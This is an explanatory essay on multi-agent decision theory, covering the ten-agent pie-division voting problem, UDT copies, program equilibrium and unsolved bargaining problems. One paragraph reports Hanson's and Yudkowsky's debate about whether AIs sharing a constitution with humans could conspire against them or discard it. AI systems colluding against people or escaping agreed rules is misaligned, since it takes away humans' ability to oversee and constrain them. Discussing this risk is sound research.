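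*Stability of Decision Systems* (Rubinstein, 1980) considers voters with more foresight, who reject an improvement if a later majority could replace it with something worse for them than what they have now. An agent with a tenth could join a coalition for a sixth and lose everything in the following vote, so she refuses. By this standard, any division in which at least five agents get something is stable, because a new majority would have to include at least one of them, and she would be risking her share. So foresight can stop the voting, but a division that gives six agents a sixth each is as stable as one that gives all ten a tenth.

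Hanson used the puzzle to suggest that if humans and AIs lived under one constitution, the AIs could not conspire against the humans, because any plot would be undercut by others. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this, and expected such agents to find a way to discard the constitution. Hanson's conclusion requires agents something like Rubinstein's voters. Agents who look only at the next vote would overturn the constitution at once, since it is itself a division that some majority can improve on.

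A strict procedure for making proposals can single out one division. Suppose the agents propose in a fixed order, and nobody gets anything if all ten proposals fail. The tenth proposer could keep almost everything, since the others would get nothing by refusing. The ninth can therefore win the votes of five agents other than the tenth by offering each a tiny share. The same reasoning applies to each earlier proposer, so the first one keeps nearly the whole pie.

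If a lottery picks each proposer instead, and every failed vote shrinks the remaining pie by a tenth, an agent who refuses an offer can expect 0.9 × 1/10 = 0.09 from the next round. This assumes that everyone bargains the same way each time. The proposer offers 0.09 to each of five agents, keeps 0.55 and leaves out the other four. This ends the outbidding, but mostly by rewarding whoever gets to propose. One of Yudkowsky's readers found it improper for a division to depend on who asks first.

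### If the ten agents are copies

Suppose the agents are selfish copies in identical rooms. None of them can propose that "A to F" take the pie, because no copy knows which of them is A. They can agree only on equal shares or on a lottery that gives each copy the same chances. Before the draw, any such plan that gives out the whole pie is worth a tenth of it to each copy.

Equal shares are better if each extra slice is worth less than the one before. If a copy values a share *x* at √*x*, a guaranteed tenth of the pie is worth about 0.32 to her. A lottery for six places, each winning a sixth of the pie, is worth about 0.24, and a lottery for the whole pie is worth 0.1.

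A lottery also brings back the original problem, because once the six winners know who they are, two of them can join the four losers and vote again. To prevent this, the copies have to bind themselves to the result before the draw, just as selfish copies in the green rooms bet had to bind themselves before they saw their walls.

Numbering the doors has a similar effect. A UDT copy chooses a mapping from numbers to votes before taking her own number into account. Under the mapping "copies 1 to 6 share the pie", she has a 6/10 chance of getting a sixth, so her expected share is again a tenth. If she cares only about the expected size of her share, this mapping is exactly as good as dividing the pie equally, and the copies need a shared rule for breaking the tie, as in Dai's two-copy game.

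Suppose the copies have seen their numbers, and copies 1 to 6 consider abandoning equal shares. Whether they would gain depends on how their decisions are linked to those of the other four. If the six decide alike and the four do nothing, each of the six gets a sixth of the pie. But if all ten follow the rule "join any coalition that offers you more", copies 7 to 10 will make an offer to two of the six, and the voting will cycle as shown in the table.

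Let *r* be the probability that the other four respond in this way, and suppose that endless voting leaves everyone with nothing. For one of the six, abandoning equal shares is worth

(1 − *r*)/6,

which is more than a tenth only if *r* is below 0.4. Closely linked copies would therefore keep equal shares. The result depends on the cost of voting, though. If the outbidding cost nothing and stopped at a random point, a copy could expect about a tenth from it, and she would have no reason to hold back.

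This is an argument rather than a theorem because it assumes a value for *r*, and there is no accepted theory of how strongly the choices of copies inside and outside the coalition are linked.

### Predicting how the other agent predicts

Yudkowsky's post also describes a more general difficulty with links like this. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent shouldn't cooperate just because she predicts that the other player will. If he would cooperate whatever she did, she could defect and get $5. She wants to cooperate only if he will cooperate if she does and defect if she defects. He wants the same from her. His choice therefore depends on how hers depends on his, which depends on how his depends on hers, and so on without end.

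Symmetry ends this regress because, as in the twin version of the game, each player can expect the other to reach the same answer, so both cooperate. Yudkowsky says his theory works only when an agent can treat the others' decisions as functions of her own choice. She can if the problem specifies how they respond, as in Newcomb's problem, or if the players are symmetrical. He had no general method for several agents with different options.

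The method fails without symmetry because a player can no longer work out the other's request by assuming that it matches their own. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask for part of $10. They get what they ask for if their requests total no more than $10, and otherwise they get nothing. If they are alike, both ask for $5. But if Alice has to pay half of her money in tax, she could still ask for $5, or she could ask for $6.67 and leave Bob $3.33, so that both take home the same amount. If Alice asks for $6.67 while Bob expects an even split and asks for $5, their requests total $11.67 and neither gets anything.

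Hanson raised a related problem in 2009, in an online discussion with Dai. One player, A, can cheat another player, B, and B can then punish A but makes himself worse off by doing so. Once A has cheated, B gains nothing by punishing her, so the standard method of reasoning backwards from the last move predicts that A will cheat and B won't punish her. Dai replied that a UDT agent in B's position doesn't update on the fact that A has cheated. If A can predict him, he does better with a policy of punishing, because it deters her.

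But Dai acknowledged that A can reason the same way. She can decide to cheat no matter what she predicts B will do, expecting him to foresee this and realize that punishing her is pointless. "Never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are both Nash equilibria. Reasoning backwards would rule out the first, but Dai no longer thought that method was reasonable for UDT agents and didn't know what could replace it.

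He wrote at the time that how UDT agents behave in multi-player games was still an open problem. He thought the missing piece was a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. An agent could use such a theory to work out how the outputs of different decision procedures are correlated.

### Programs that read each other's code

Players can make the link explicit if they can inspect each other's decision procedures. In *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most $1 instead of $3. The two programs therefore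 form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The test for an exact copy is fragile because two programs that do the same thing will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. Oesterheld (2018) tries to fix this weakness in *Robust program equilibrium*. Bárász and others (2014) proposed a different remedy, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

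Two such programs will cooperate with each other, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *P* is provable, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so each cooperates and *P* is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it has a finite proof of *P*, and both programs cooperate without working through an endless chain of predictions about each other.

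Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) strengthened the theory of such programs for two-player games in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They settled an open question about two of the programs and checked their results with the proof-checking software Lean.

Oesterheld's program runs the other program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations, but the chain ends after about twenty steps on average, and both cooperate.

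With ten players, the chain of simulations would become a tree. Each simulation would have a 95 percent chance of starting nine more, so their number could grow without limit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach and ensures that the programs still stop with more than two players. It also covers players who need each other's private information to cooperate.

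### Enforcing a division without choosing one

Programs of this kind can enforce far more than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz proved that in two-player games, programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as she could secure against an opponent trying to hurt her (a "folk theorem" summarised in Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other and share a source of randomness. They also show that without shared randomness, such programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

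The folk theorem doesn't narrow down how the players split the $10. A hostile opponent can hold either player to nothing, so every split is a program equilibrium. A program that always asks for $6 and one that always asks for $4 are in equilibrium, just as two programs that always ask for $5 are. A more flexible program does worse against an inflexible one. For example, a program that asks for whatever the other leaves gets $1 against a program that always asks for $9.

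One of Yudkowsky's readers concluded that asymmetric games are hard because fair division is hard, not because of the regress. If everyone accepted the same procedure as fair, programs could enforce its result. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which doesn't depend on the scale of either player's payoffs and so would give Alice and Bob $5 each before tax. But Alice may prefer a procedure that equalises what they take home, and reading Bob's code gives her no reason to accept a different one.

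Program equilibrium helps even less with dividing the pie. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it for any number of players, and the definition requires only that no player can gain by changing her own program alone. If all ten agents vote for the same division, one of them can't change the result by voting differently, so every division is a Nash equilibrium even without programs. The instability arises when six agents change their votes together, which the definition ignores. Programs could hold a coalition together by making each member's loyalty depend on the others' code, but that would only make it more valuable to belong to the first coalition.

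*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) tries to make program equilibrium practical by using language models to interpret other players' code, so that programs don't have to find formal proofs. This may make it easier for agents to recognise a conditional promise, but they still have to agree on what to promise.

### Whether every game has a right answer

Slepnev doubted that a better theory of individual choice would solve such problems. He argued that if one program could maximise its payoff well in every game, two copies of it could play any game against each other, and the result would serve as the uniquely fair outcome. He thought such a canonical solution was extremely unlikely to exist, judging from the literature on bargaining.

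By 2023 Dai had also become less confident in UDT, the theory he had started. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he wasn't sure UDT was even on the right track, and that it made game theory more confusing than it is for CDT agents. His list of unsolved problems includes how humans, who can't read their own source code, could reason about logical correlations.

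In another problem on the list, two UDT agents and one CDT agent know that one of them is a CDT agent, but not which one, and a random pair plays the prisoner's dilemma. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a UDT agent expects 1/2 × $3 + 1/2 × $0 = $1.50 if the UDT agents cooperate, and $1 if they defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agent defects and gets $5 whenever it plays. If it became a UDT agent, all three would cooperate and it would get only $3. Dai asks why UDT should count as an advance if a CDT agent has a good reason not to adopt it.

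In the comments, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argued that no theory could give a unique best answer in every game. Her example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather that the other swerved. Any sensible driver swerves if the opponent is a rock that can only go straight. If an ideal theory gave a unique outcome for every game, two drivers who followed it would have to reach a symmetrical outcome, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against a follower of the theory than another follower would. Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so it doesn't raise the same puzzle as a CDT agent who prefers to stay as it is.

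Kosoy was developing her own theory, then unpublished, in which each agent starts by demanding the best result it could get and gradually lowers its demand. Once a coalition can guarantee its members' demands, it fixes its strategy, and the remaining agents keep lowering their demands. She expects two sufficiently similar agents to reach an efficient outcome this way. With more than two agents, rival coalitions may be possible, and chance may decide which one forms. The outcome can then be inefficient even if the game is symmetrical and the agents are identical.

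If ten identical agents divided the pie by this method, they would lower their demands together until each asked for a sixth. Any six could then form a coalition, and the other four would get nothing. The outbidding would end there only because the six had fixed their strategy, whereas Hanson's agents can vote again.

Kosoy said that some of her claims were half-baked, and she corrected several of them during the discussion. But she thought that later work had supported the intuition behind UDT, and that the open problems were closer to a solution than Dai's list suggested. Dai replied that he was still comfortable calling most of them "wide open".
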